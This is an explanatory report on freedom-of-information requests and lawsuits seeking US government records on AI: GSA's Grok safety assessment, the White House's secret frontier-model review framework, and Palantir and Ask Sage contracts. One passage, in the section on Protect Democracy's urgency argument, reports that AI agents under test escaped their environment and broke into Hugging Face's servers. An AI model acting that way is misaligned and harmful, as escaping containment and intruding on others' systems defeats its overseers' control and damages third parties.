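The letter does not explain the word "final", but Exemption 5 is the likely reason. A request for decisions rather than deliberations gives the agency less to withhold and less to argue about in court. But staff usually raise concerns before a decision, so a request for final records alone could miss the warnings that Public Citizen most wants to see. The phrase "completed reviews" helps somewhat, because a staff report can be complete without being the agency's decision. OMB could still reply that the opening words limit the whole request to final records, or that GSA never sent it the report.

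Exemption 5 covers messages within and between agencies, so it would not normally cover communications with a company seeking government business, such as xAI. OMB would have to rely mainly on Exemption 4 to withhold what xAI wrote.

If OMB received the letter on the day it was sent, its 20 working days to make a determination ended on August 11, 2026. An extension for unusual circumstances would have moved the deadline to August 25. The same dates apply to GSA if its request arrived that day. No substantive response from either agency or lawsuit over the requests is publicly known. Public Citizen did not ask OMB for expedited processing, but it could have sued once the deadline passed without a determination.

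### A decision or a piece of advice

Whether GSA must release the leaked report under FOIA depends heavily on who had the power to decide. Whitman (2025), in *AI strategies and compliance plan*, calls the agency's AI governance board a "decisional body" and places a committee under it to review proposed uses. In another version of the plan, GSA's *Artificial intelligence compliance plan*, an AI Safety Team assesses risks while the board sets policy and risk thresholds. Under either arrangement, a safety report that a team sends to senior officials looks like advice, while the data office's September 2025 determination and Gruenbaum's later choice to keep Grok on sale look like decisions.

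The Supreme Court ruled on a similar problem in 2021, in a case brought by the Sierra Club. Staff at two federal wildlife agencies had drafted opinions concluding that a proposed regulation would jeopardize protected species. Their superiors never adopted the drafts, and the regulation changed. The Court let the agencies withhold the drafts, even though they contained the staff's final view of the original proposal, because the agencies had not settled on them as their own position. GSA could make the same argument about Grok, and it would be a good one. If it succeeded, the public could get a memo approving the model but not the assessment that advised against general use.

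A requester could respond that the Court also said an agency cannot hide a decision by calling it a draft, so a document's practical effect counts. Grok stayed off USAi, and GSA's staff lost access to it for months. If the safety team's findings were enough to cause this, the report worked as a decision about GSA's internal use, regardless of what happened to the agreement. Whitman's statement to FedScoop that GSA approves model families "based on their passing" its tests supports this view, but his plan to ask the safety board for its opinion is evidence against it. Emails showing who kept Grok off the platform, and on whose authority, would probably settle the question.

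Even if the report is advice, it must contain facts, and Exemption 5 generally does not protect factual material that an agency can separate from the deliberations. The number of prompts, the settings, the model version and the rate of unsafe answers are facts, while a sentence recommending that GSA remove Grok from sale is an opinion. GSA might plausibly argue that a handful of hand-picked examples reveals the staff's thinking, but that argument is much less plausible for the complete output of a standard test that GSA runs on every model. Whitman writes that the USAi console can run standardized test suites and export the results for internal reviews or outside audits. If the team kept similar files for Grok, a requester could ask for them separately and leave any dispute over the recommendation for later.

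GSA would also have to show that release would cause foreseeable harm, for example by making its testers less candid. Only an official disclosure can cancel the exemption, so the leak does not. But the leak makes it harder for GSA to explain how releasing sentences that newspapers have already printed would do further harm.

### GSA's results and xAI's information

Exemption 4 should protect much less of the assessment. The results did not come from xAI, because GSA's staff wrote the prompts, ran the tests and scored the answers, much as government staff did with the hearing aids in the 1969 case. The agency also may not have needed confidential access. Whitman told FedScoop that GSA gained a way to study Grok 3 when it became available on Microsoft's commercial cloud service. xAI might object that a bad score would hurt sales, but information is not commercial merely because it is embarrassing.

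xAI would have a stronger claim over anything private that it gave GSA, such as an unpublished system prompt, details of its training data or an internal account of what went wrong in July 2025. The safety team's search for a root cause may well mix such material with its own experiments. GSA would then have to redact the company's explanation and release the experiments, unless another exemption applied. It could not plausibly treat the 42-cent price as secret after advertising it.

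Some of GSA's prompts might help people misuse Grok. This is a fair reason for caution, but FOIA has no general exemption for unclassified information that someone could abuse.

### The leak and the official record

The leak gave the public the report's main conclusion, a few quotations and an account of how senior officials reacted. People familiar with the matter also told the Journal that the National Security Agency had found particular security concerns with Grok in a classified review in November 2024, and that the Pentagon's responsible AI team had circulated memos questioning whether the model met government standards. Exemption 1 would probably block a request for the NSA review, and a request for the memos would raise the same Exemption 5 dispute as GSA's report. FOIA may not cover Wiles's call to xAI at all, because she works in the White House Office and a phone call may leave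 no record. If GSA kept copies of Forst's warnings, a request for them would have a better chance, though Exemption 5 might cover them too.

Neither press coverage of the leak nor FOIA requests have produced the test data an outsider would need to check the conclusion. FOIA requests can yield records about GSA's AI work, however. Democracy Forward, a legal group, obtained records through an earlier request and cited them, along with public reports, in describing GSA's central role in spreading AI tools across the government. It has also sued GSA, OMB and two other agencies for records on the use of AI to cut regulations. Neither the request nor the lawsuit concerned Grok's safety.

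Agencies have revealed more about Grok through proactive disclosure, in their published inventories of AI uses. Reuters' *Grok falls flat in Washington, undercutting SpaceX's AI growth story* counted more than 400 entries for 2025 that named a vendor. Only three involved xAI or Grok, compared with 234 for technology based on OpenAI's models. The inventories typically leave out national security uses, so they contain little information about the Pentagon.

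One of the three was a pilot at the Energy Department's Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. According to FedScoop's *An Energy Department-run national lab is piloting xAI’s Grok*, the pilot began at the end of June 2025, before GSA's agreement. The inventory the department published in 2026 still listed the pre-deployment testing and the AI impact assessment as in progress. A requester could ask for both documents by name once they are finished.

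The leak also makes a request to GSA easier to write. Public Citizen's letter to OMB does not mention the leaked report, but a new request could quote the report's main finding and ask for the document that contains it, along with its date, attachments and test results. GSA could still claim exemptions, but it would struggle to argue that the description was too vague or that it could not find the report.

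## The lawsuit over the White House framework for reviewing AI models

Public Citizen's requests about Grok have brought no publicly known answer. A month after those requests, Protect Democracy asked four agencies for records about the White House's framework for reviewing AI models before release. It sued them, and within three months of its first letter it had a list of 30 records. The government withheld every page of the records, but the list shows which exemptions officials rely on to keep their dealings with AI developers private, and for which documents.

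### The order, the directive and the framework

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. It concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The order gave officials 60 days to build a classified benchmarking process that sets the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and to create a voluntary framework for dealing with developers. The Office of Senator Budd notes that the order gave the benchmarking work to the Treasury Secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) summarizes the framework described in the order: the government would tell a developer whether its model was covered, and the developer would give officials up to 30 days of exclusive access to the model and allow the selection of "trusted partners" who could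 use it before its general release.

The order does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance of models, but Mondaq observes that participation may be close to mandatory in practice because of what companies risk by staying out. On June 12, for example, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with a directive that led to the worldwide suspension of two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. BIS relied on export-control powers it had never before used to control access to an AI model. Access to Mythos 5 returned first for an undisclosed set of trusted partners, and BIS lifted the controls entirely on June 30. Around the same time, OpenAI agreed to limit its new models to partners the government had vetted.

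Protect Democracy did not ask for the directive or the reasoning behind it. The government would likely claim Exemption 3 if someone requested either, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 generally bars the release of licensing decisions and related information unless the Commerce Secretary finds that release is in the national interest.

On July 14, the White House announced GOLD EAGLE, the software vulnerability clearinghouse that the same order had called for. The two-page press release named no participating companies, terms or legal authority.

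The review framework followed on August 1, without a press release. A White House official told reporters that the framework "was complete by the deadline" (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft. When asked what the framework contained, an official replied that just because things are unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", a remark that became central to the lawsuit. On August 4, several technology companies went to Washington to review the text (Forlini, *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). The administration planned to give details only to companies taking part in the process (Axios, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

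Some of the framework's contents leaked immediately. Sources told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that it covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but excludes open models and does not clearly define "state of the art". It would also reportedly restrict the developer's employees from using a model during the 30-day review and keep the model in a high-security environment that logs every access.

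The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) lists the stated reasons for secrecy as national security and the document's evolving nature. Neil Chilson, who heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a think tank, told the site that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the program works. Protect Democracy based its case on the same distinction and told the court that it was not seeking classified information.

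### Four requests and an early lawsuit

On August 7, Protect Democracy sent the same six-item request to BIS, the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) and the Treasury Department. FOIA would apply if any one of these agencies had a copy of the framework in its files. But each request had its own time limit, and the agencies handled the requests differently.

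El-Mallawany, who sent the letters for the group, states in *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany* (2026) that BIS and the Treasury did not acknowledge them. OSTP replied on August 17 that it could not accept requests sent as attachments. El-Mallawany pasted the text into an email on August 25, and the group accepts that OSTP's time limits ran from that day. Using an attachment therefore delayed the start of those limits by 18 days, including the eight the group took to resend the request.

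ONCD also emailed on August 17, its deadline for deciding whether to expedite the request. It gave the request a tracking number, 26-F-142, and said limited resources would delay its response, but did not mention expedited processing or the fee waiver. El-Mallawany treated the email as a refusal and appealed the next day under ONCD's FOIA regulation, which was still only proposed. ONCD had answered another group more clearly in December 2025, when it took six days to refuse to expedite a request about policies on misinformation, according to that group, America First Legal (2026).

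Protect Democracy sued on September 1, relying on the separate right to have a court review disputes over expedited processing. In 2004, the federal trial court in Washington held that a requester can challenge a refusal to expedite in court without first appealing within the agency. A requester who had to wait out the ordinary time limit before challenging the refusal would already have lost much of the benefit of priority.

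This argument was strongest against BIS and the Treasury, which had clearly missed the 10-day limit. The claim against ONCD required the judge to read a vague email as a refusal, but under any other reading ONCD had missed the limit too. The claim against OSTP was weaker because OSTP's new 10-day period ran until September 4. The suit also demanded the records themselves, and the government could have objected to that demand on the grounds that no agency had yet used up its 20 working days.

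The group asked the judge to order the agencies to grant expedited processing, prove by September 15 that they had searched properly, and release all nonexempt records with a Vaughn index by September 30.

### Why the group wanted the records within weeks

Under the three-part test for urgency used by the federal appeals court in Washington, a request must concern a matter of current exigency to the public, delay must threaten a significant recognized interest, and the subject must be federal government activity. Protect Democracy had twice before persuaded judges that it is primarily engaged in disseminating information, and press coverage of the framework was heavy, so the main dispute was about the harm from delay.

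Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) first noted that GOLD EAGLE's protections under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 would expire on September 30. An official had said that without renewal the effort would be "fundamentally challenged". Congress would have to vote on the protections without knowing how the program used them. The group also pointed out that developers release new frontier models every few weeks or months. Officials presumably apply the framework to each release, so by the end of an ordinary lawsuit they would have made several rounds of decisions under rules that outsiders could not check.

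It compared the government's silence with the response to a security incident in July. AI agents that OpenAI was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI and two independent research groups published detailed accounts of the incident within about six weeks. Outside experts still could not find out whether the government's review tests for that kind of behavior.

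Other people described decisions they had to make without seeing the rules. Josh Becker, a California state senator, wrote that the legislature could not align a pending AI standards bill with a framework it could not read. Griff Bohm, whose firm invests in companies that check AI systems for safety, supported government review of AI models before release but wanted to know what it required. Arthur Rothrock runs a litigation-software company that lost access to Anthropic's models on June 12. He wrote that about 100 approved organizations reportedly get early access to covered models, and that his company cannot learn whether its competitors are among them.

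Some of these reasons are stronger than others. Judges have ordered fast processing of records about the census, an impeachment and upcoming elections, all of which would have lost most of their usefulness after a known date. The September 30 expiry resembles those cases, although the Senate had already voted to move it to December 11. Becker's reason may have come too late, since California's constitution generally bars the legislature from passing bills after August 31 in even-numbered years.

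The pace of model releases is the argument most specific to AI. If the public learns of a rule a year late, the process it describes may no longer exist. But this argument has no end date. If a judge accepted it on its own, almost any request about frontier models would qualify for faster processing, and other requests would wait longer.

The group also said little in its memorandum about cases in which judges denied injunctions. It cited a 2025 ruling, *Democracy Forward Foundation v. Office of Management and Budget*, to argue that news coverage can show urgency, but the judge in that case denied an injunction because the requester had not shown that delay would compromise a significant interest, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. FOIA Advisor reports another denial in April 2026, in a case over training documents for the Justice Department staff who redacted the Jeffrey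 Epstein files. Judge McFadden also denied EPIC an injunction in the 2019 case about the AI commission, though he later let its claim for expedited processing proceed.

### The September agreement and the October refusal

No ruling on Protect Democracy's motion is publicly known. The two sides reached an agreement instead. In a joint status report on September 15, the group narrowed its request to four categories, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) lists:

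- the text of the framework
- records given to AI companies that disclose the terms for taking part in GOLD EAGLE
- documents identifying the trusted partners
- records identifying the legal authority for both programs

The group originally wanted the names of all companies that took part in either program, or that officials had invited or considered. It later asked only for the names of the trusted partners, the organizations that receive early access to a model. The agencies then had less to search, but they also no longer had to identify the developers that had joined.

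ONCD answered for all four agencies on Friday, October 30, with a letter and a Vaughn index. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration had declined to produce key documents despite the September agreement. The refusal may conflict with the agreement less than this suggests, because agreements of this kind usually settle what an agency will search for and when it will answer, and leave it free to claim exemptions.

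The answer came 84 days after the requests and 59 days after the lawsuit. That is fairly quick, and agencies often don't prepare an index until they ask a judge to rule in their favor. But it came a month after September 30, the date on which the group had based its strongest argument for speed.

### What the index lists

The index divides into three parts, as Bot Mutiny describes it:

| Records | Date in 2026 | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
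|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", a Word document | July 31 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security | May 24 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI labs identifying trusted partners (emails and one Commerce letter) | June 25 to September 17 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The government withheld every page, but its index confirms that the framework exists as a finished-looking document, with a title and a date one day before the deadline. The index also shows that officials were naming trusted partners by June 25, more than a month before the framework's date. At least some organizations therefore got early access before the government had finished writing the rules for it. The Commerce letter may concern the partial return of Mythos 5 in late June, but the letter's date is not public.

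The index includes no record of GOLD EAGLE's terms of participation, possibly because nobody wrote any. The program was changing, and a September 8 briefing by the law firm Faegre Drinker, *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026), described its implementation as narrowed. Another agency may also hold the terms, since the order told the Treasury to consult the Defense and Homeland Security departments, which Protect Democracy did not sue. Or the search may have missed them, and Protect Democracy can challenge the search separately from the exemptions.

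### Classifying a framework that an official called unclassified

The official's remark of August 3 is the most obvious reply to the claim that Exemption 1 covers the framework, but it is limited evidence. The speaker was anonymous, the quoted words refer to unclassified "things" in general, and an official can be wrong about a document's status. Under the case law in Washington, an agency loses Exemption 1 only if the government has already officially released the same specific information, and an anonymous comment about a document's status does not release its contents.

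The government could also have classified the framework later. The 2009 executive order on classified information allows an agency to classify a record after someone has requested it, provided nobody has officially released it. Officials must then decide document by document, and the agency's head, deputy head or senior official for classification must personally take part in or direct the work. The date of classification is one of the most important facts missing from public accounts of the index. If officials classified the framework before August 3, the remark was a mistake, but if they did so after August 7, the government must show that it followed this procedure.

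Judges have accepted late claims about national security. The Department of Justice's *N.Y. Times Co. v. U.S. Defense Counterintelligence & Security Agency* (2026) describes a case about a two-page list of any security clearances that Elon Musk held. Almost five months after the judge's first opinion, the government persuaded her to let it remove more information from the second page.

The August 4 meeting is harder for the government to explain. Officials may show classified information only to people who have a security clearance, have signed a nondisclosure agreement and need to know the information. If everyone in the room met those conditions, officials could have shown them the framework even if it was classified. Large AI companies have some cleared staff. If some of the visitors had no clearance, officials either regarded the text as unclassified that day or broke their own rules.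 To find out, Protect Democracy would need the attendance list and any nondisclosure forms, but it didn't request either.

In its letter, ONCD claims that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". The 2009 order uses "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret information and "serious damage" for Secret, so it is unclear which level ONCD means. A judge would want a sworn statement that gives the level, the official responsible and the expected harm.

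Disclosure could plausibly cause harm. The framework may explain how the government protects a model that is unusually good at breaking into computers, and a foreign intelligence service would like to know where the model is held and who can access it. This is a good reason to withhold the security arrangements, but a much weaker one for withholding the steps by which a company submits a model or the criteria for choosing partners. The 2009 order also forbids classifying information to restrain competition. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that much of the industry did not know the thresholds or the partners, so excluded companies have a complaint, but it would be hard to prove that officials intended to restrain competition.

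### Privilege for a document that companies have read

Exemption 5 gives the government a second ground for withholding the framework if its classification claim fails. ONCD's letter cited the privileges for presidential communications, deliberations and lawyers' advice.

The deliberative privilege is a weak basis for withholding the framework, because a White House official had said that the framework was complete. The Supreme Court held in 1975 that an agency cannot use this privilege for documents that contain its effective law and policy. The government can answer that the framework is voluntary and still changing, and Forlini's report of the August 4 meeting does refer to a "current draft". But officials were approving partners throughout the summer, so they were using some set of rules or practices, and a policy does not remain a draft indefinitely just because officials expect to revise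 it.

The companies' involvement further weakens this privilege. In 2001 the Supreme Court refused to apply Exemption 5 to papers that Native American tribes had sent to the Interior Department, because the tribes were promoting their own interests in a dispute over water. AI developers also have their own interests in how the government reviews their models, so the comments that three of them sent on the draft would probably fall outside Exemption 5. The framework itself is different because officials wrote it. But the government showed the text to the companies it concerns, which makes it hard to claim that release would chill frank discussion inside the government.

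The presidential privilege is more promising for the government, because it can cover final documents as well as drafts. An agency can withhold a record that contains communications with the President or close White House advisers, but it cannot extend the privilege to ordinary agency work. In 2004, the appeals court in Washington refused to apply the privilege to agency documents that never reached the President's office. Sam Hammond, AI policy director at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, slightly overstated these limits when he told The Daily Signal that ONCD and the agencies carrying out the framework "do not have executive privilege". The result may depend on whether Trump or his immediate staff reviewed the framework, or whether agencies wrote and adopted it under the June order.

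A 2013 ruling by the trial court in Washington helps Protect Democracy's case. The government had used the presidential privilege to withhold an unclassified directive on foreign aid that President Obama had signed and that officials had distributed widely among agencies. The judge ordered its release and criticized the practice of governing by "secret law". Unlike that directive, the framework has reached readers outside the government. If the framework is properly classified, however, the ruling will not help, because Exemption 1 alone would justify withholding it.

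### The 2015 Act as a ground for secrecy

The government's use of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act is the least expected part of the index. The Act meets the formal conditions of Exemption 3, so the agency need not show harm where the Act applies.

The protection covers "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" that someone shares with the government under the Act. An indicator is information needed to describe or identify a threat, such as a flaw in a program or a method of exploiting one. A defensive measure detects, prevents or reduces a threat. An AI developer's report to GOLD EAGLE about a newly found software flaw would be a clear example of protected information, but the index lists no GOLD EAGLE reports, and Protect Democracy did not ask for any.

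The framework is a much worse fit. Government officials wrote it, so no company shared it with them. The government's best argument is that some passages repeat what developers told officials about protecting their models and describe defensive measures. This might justify redacting a few paragraphs, but it would not cover the definition of a covered model or the length of the review.

The government could argue that a lab gave it the names of trusted partners so that these customers could find and fix weaknesses before attackers gained the same abilities. An email stating that a particular power company needs early access because of a specific flaw would come close to a threat indicator, but the company's name alone would not, because it does not describe a threat. If courts accepted the broader reading, agencies could apply the Act to almost anything a developer tells them about a model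 with cyber abilities, which now includes most leading models. This claim would then matter more for future requests than the seven-page framework itself.

The Act's expiry date matters less here than in the argument over urgency. Congress kept the protections in place for information shared before any lapse, and the latest record in the index dates from September 17.

### The names of the trusted partners

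Exemption 4 would normally be a strong ground for withholding a company's customer list. The government says the trusted partners come from confidential customer lists that labs submitted to ONCD for national security purposes. If a lab keeps its list private and ONCD promised to do the same, the list meets the Supreme Court's 2019 test for confidential information. A rival could use it to approach the lab's best customers, so even the stricter judges might find foreseeable harm.

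However, a list of trusted partners differs from a customer list because a lab chooses its own customers, while the emails identify partners "cleared" for access, which suggests that officials made or approved the final choice. That choice is government information, although it may be impossible to disclose it without revealing a customer too. The exemption also applies to each name separately, so a partner's name is no longer secret if the partner has announced its early access or a lab has named it in publicity. The agency must also show that the names are commercial, as in the 2023 case about contractors' names.

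National security may be the better reason to withhold the names. A complete list of organizations holding an unreleased model with strong hacking abilities would show attackers whom to target. The classification order allows the government to classify a collection of facts that reveal more together than separately, so it could defend keeping the whole list secret even if some partners are publicly known. But the government emailed the names to the labs. Officials are not allowed to send classified information over ordinary email, so the argument depends partly on which system they used and whether the messages were marked classified at the time.

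The public also has a strong interest in the names, because early access is worth money. Protect Democracy wants to know whether the government chooses partners fairly or rewards political friends. Exemption 4 does not allow for weighing that interest. Partial disclosure could partly serve that interest, for example by giving the number of partners and their industries without naming them, if the emails contain such details.

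### The draft order and the missing legal basis

The government's claim to withhold the draft executive order is probably its strongest. Officials wrote it nine days before Trump signed the final version, and it includes a discussion of legal authority between ONCD and the Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department unit that advises the executive branch on the law. That makes it both a draft and either a request for legal advice or a record of that advice. In 2014 the appeals court in Washington let the Justice Department withhold an opinion from the same office about the FBI's access to telephone records, because the FBI had not adopted the opinion as its own policy.

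Parts of the draft may match the order the government later published. Releasing only those parts would still show which passages had changed, and the deliberative privilege usually protects that information.

Protect Democracy asked for records that identify the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE, and the government cited only this draft in its index. If the search was adequate, the four agencies hold no final record that states the legal basis for either program. An agency that had such a record would find it difficult to withhold a citation to the statute, because a citation that the government relies on as its settled position would not be privileged. The government might reply that it needs little authority to accept what companies offer voluntarily. That would be reasonable if the program were voluntary in practice, but the June directive to Anthropic makes it harder to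 consider the framework in isolation.

### Sixty pages with nothing to release

The government also told Protect Democracy that it could not reasonably separate any part of the 60 pages for release. The group had anticipated this and, in the August letters collected in its published file, asked each agency to state what proportion of a document is exempt and how the exempt material is spread through it.

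For the framework, the claim is hard to believe without more explanation. Officials who classify a document must normally mark each portion as classified or unclassified. If every paragraph is marked classified, the government's position is consistent, though surprising for rules that it discussed with several companies. If some paragraphs are marked unclassified, it has to justify withholding those under Exemption 3 or 5. Some of the text presumably repeats the published order, such as the 30-day limit, and releasing text already published in the Federal Register would do no harm.

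The emails average fewer than two pages. With the partners' names removed, they might still show the date, the sender, the lab that received the message and any conditions on access. The government could respond that these details would reveal which lab was about to release a model and when. That concern is reasonable while a model is under review but weaker after its release, and most of the messages may concern models that are now on sale. Judges presume that an agency has released what it can, but a requester can overcome that presumption with evidence. Judges must also consider whether the agency could release more, even if the requester does not raise the question.

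### After October 30

Protect Democracy has not publicly reported a ruling on the exemptions, and no later filing in the case is publicly known. Usually, the government next asks for judgment without a trial, supported by sworn statements from officials, and the requester opposes it. The judge could also choose to read the 60 pages of records, which would take an afternoon.

The decision could still take a long time. In a case filed in 2021 about royalties paid to government scientists, the government withheld payment information under Exemptions 3, 4 and 6. Four years later, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) rejected the Exemption 6 claim but found a factual dispute that prevented judgment for either side. A dispute over which partners' names are confidential could stall the same way.

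Hammond also filed a FOIA request for the text, separate from Protect Democracy's. More than two dozen organizations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, according to Semafor. They argued in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that secrecy would reduce public trust in the government and that open debate would help the government keep its lead over China.

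Congress may obtain the framework before the plaintiffs do. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November 2026, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that incoming committee leaders have promised to investigate AI companies and ties between the White House and industry. From January, a committee could subpoena the framework, and FOIA's exemptions do not authorize agencies to withhold information from Congress. The White House could still claim executive privilege, and a committee that obtained a classified copy could not simply publish it.

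## Government contracts with Palantir and a military AI supplier

Protect Democracy asked about programs that AI developers join voluntarily, so there may be no contract. When an agency buys AI, it routinely publishes some facts about the purchase. A requester can look those up before asking for the rest.

### What the government publishes and what suppliers contest

Under a 2006 law, the government lists its contract awards on a public website, USAspending.gov. An entry normally gives the supplier, the buying office, the dates, the money committed and a short description. HigherGov, a commercial database of such awards, has an entry for a February 2025 contract between an Army office and Ask Sage, a company that gives government employees access to AI models from many developers. The entry, which anyone can read, shows that the contract lasts five years, received one bid, and has a $200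 million ceiling, of which the Army has used about 10%.

Agencies must usually also publish a justification when they make a large purchase without full competition. 404 Media's *This Is Palantir’s Justification for Building ICE’s Master Database* describes a procurement document about ImmigrationOS, a system that Palantir was building to help find people flagged for deportation. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) published the document, so nobody had to file a request for it.

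These sources rarely include the contract itself. Suppliers often object to releasing the prices of individual items, such as a user license or an hour of an engineer's time. In 2008 the federal appeals court in Washington let a supplier block the release of item prices in a contract for repairing Air Force jet engines. But in 2016 a federal trial court in New York held that Exemption 4 did not cover the daily bed rates in ICE's contracts with private detention companies, because the government had negotiated those rates and so had not obtained them from the companies. A requester based in New York can sue there, which may be better in a dispute over prices. Sometimes the agency advertises the price itself, as GSA did with its 42-cent Grok agreement.

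Technical annexes are harder to get because they describe how a product works, the kind of information Exemption 4 protects most readily. A separate procurement law bars agencies from releasing a proposal that a company submitted in a competition, unless the contract incorporates it.

Terms of use set out what the agency may do with the product, and for military AI they are probably the most important part of the contract. On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies, including Google, OpenAI and SpaceX, for AI on its classified networks. Newsmax's *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems* (2026) reports, citing an unnamed person familiar with one agreement, that it required human oversight of missions in which AI acts autonomously or semi-autonomously. Anthropic was by then fighting the Pentagon in court, after asking for contract terms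 against fully autonomous weapons and the surveillance of Americans. If a company claims that it keeps such terms private so that rivals cannot see what it conceded, a requester could rely on the reasoning in the New York case, because the government negotiated the terms and they limit what officials may do.

### One request about Palantir, sent to several agencies

Palantir sells data-analysis and AI software to many parts of the federal government. On June 18, 2025, American Oversight, a nonprofit watchdog, sent the same request about the company to a group of agencies. American Oversight's later complaint reproduces the text, which asked for:

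- all contracts and other written agreements with Palantir
- emails between named senior officials and the company
- those officials' emails containing any of six terms, such as "Palantir" or "Thiel", after its co-founder Peter Thiel
- rules on Palantir's access to personal or sensitive data
- final directives on sharing data with it
- any analysis Palantir had given the agency based on the agency's own records

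The request covered March 1, 2025 to the date of each search. Ten months later, five of the agencies had responded as follows:

| Agency | Acknowledged | What followed | Pages released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) | July 2, 2025, after a second submission | Notice of an extension on September 4 | None |
| Department of Homeland Security | June 24, 2025 | Nothing | None |
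| ICE | June 24, 2025 | Nothing | None |
| Internal Revenue Service (IRS) | June 18, 2025 | Interim response on February 26, 2026 | 619, with redactions |
| Social Security Administration (SSA) | June 18, 2025 | Messages about fees and a longer deadline | None |

The CDC claimed its extension about five weeks after the normal deadline of 20 working days had passed. The IRS took 253 days to produce its 619 pages, all from the part of the request about contracts, and said it would keep working on the rest. On April 8 it resent what it had already released.

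American Oversight had also written to other agencies. In May 2026 it posted *DOD for Records Related to Palantir Contracts and ENDOR* (2026), a Defense Department release about a Palantir system that manages logistics. The posting does not identify the request that led to the release, so it is unclear whether that request belongs to the same group.

### What the IRS contract papers revealed

American Oversight shared IRS contract papers with The Intercept, which described them in *Palantir Is Helping Trump’s IRS Conduct “Massive-Scale” Data Mining* (2026). These are probably the 619 pages, since the article appeared two months after the release and concerns the same kind of record.

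The papers describe Lead and Case Analytics, a Palantir platform that IRS criminal investigators have used since 2018, at a cost of more than $130 million. It lets them search for links among individual tax returns, Affordable Care Act data, bank statements and all available data from the Treasury's financial crimes unit. Investigators can map a suspect's relationships through calls, texts and emails, and use internet addresses to identify more people. The contract papers also provide for searching cryptocurrency wallets identified on seized servers. Palantir's engineers continue to update these functions with IRS staff.

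The released records show much more than a spending database would. USAspending.gov shows that the IRS paid Palantir, but not that the software brings health-insurance data and bank records together in one search. The redactions evidently left the description of the system readable.

The papers contain much less about how the IRS uses the system. American Oversight's director, Chioma Chukwu, told The Intercept that the question was not only what the software can do but "who it will be used against". A contract can list the data sets and search functions but would not normally name targets or record why an investigator ran a search. The officials' emails and the rules on data access might provide some of that information, but the IRS had released neither when American Oversight sued.

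Another request to the IRS produced contract papers. 404 Media's *Here is the Contract for Palantir’s Super API for the IRS* published five documents about a new Palantir interface meant to give any app the agency chooses access to IRS data. The Treasury had already announced the project in general terms. One document explains that criminal investigators had no central system for managing cases and kept files in folders on individual agents' computers and in locked cabinets. The IRS released this unflattering information, so it seems fairly willing to disclose what it buys from Palantir, although it is slow to do so.

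### The lawsuit and Social Security's fee argument

American Oversight sued the five agencies on April 21, 2026. It alleged that they had failed to search adequately and had wrongly withheld records, and it asked for all nonexempt records within 20 days of a court order. The group said it wanted to know how agencies were using personal data and what safeguards they had against misuse (American Oversight, 2026).

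Four of the agencies filed ordinary answers in May, but SSA asked the judge to dismiss the claims against it. *Notwithstanding FOIA, SSA Moves to Dismiss Palantir Records Suit* (Blutstein, 2026) describes SSA's argument. A section of the Social Security Act lets SSA charge the full cost of handling requests unrelated to its benefit programs, "notwithstanding" FOIA. SSA argued that a court hearing a FOIA case therefore cannot review those fees, and that American Oversight could not challenge the search or the withholding until it agreed to pay. A federal appeals court in New York had accepted the fee argument in 2025, and a trial court in Maryland did the same in May 2026.

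In a separate case about SSA records, the ACLU's *Plaintiff's Status Report* stated that the group could not pay estimated fees "in excess of $200,000". If SSA can charge that much with no review under FOIA, it can keep a nonprofit from getting records without claiming an exemption, and the fee waiver that public-interest groups normally rely on does little to help them.

SSA withdrew its motion on September 17, so Judge Reggie Walton never ruled on the argument. SSA could still raise it against other requesters. According to the docket in Gibson (2026), *American Oversight v. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention*, Walton ordered the parties in October to propose a timetable for legal arguments. They filed a report on November 2, and he set new deadlines four days later. Nearly 18 months after the request, no ruling on the records is publicly known.

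### Eighteen redacted pages from the Air Force

In December 2023 the Air Force Research Laboratory paid Ask Sage $109,490 for something listed in the public procurement record as "Ask Sage: Generative AI Acquisition Accelerator". To find out what that meant, 404 Media requested all procurement records about the contract. Its February 2025 article *Air Force Documents on Gen AI Test Are Just Whole Pages* reported that the laboratory sent a 19-page presentation with 18 pages fully redacted. The article does not name the exemptions the laboratory cited.

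According to the one readable page, Ask Sage would explore how Air Force purchasing staff could use its product, what benefits to expect, and what a second phase should achieve. Ask Sage's founder, Nicolas Chaillan, a former chief software officer of the Air Force, told 404 Media by email that this was a feasibility study. He said the Air Force received only a report and did not license or use the product under the study. He also said the work was not classified, which makes Exemption 1 an unlikely ground for withholding the rest.

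Exemption 4 is the most likely basis for the withholding. The mention of a second phase suggests a federal research program for small businesses, in which the first phase tests whether an idea is feasible. If the presentation was Ask Sage's own proposal, the laboratory had a reasonable case for withholding the technical details. But a proposal normally repeats what the customer asked for, so it is hard to believe that all 18 pages contained only technical details.

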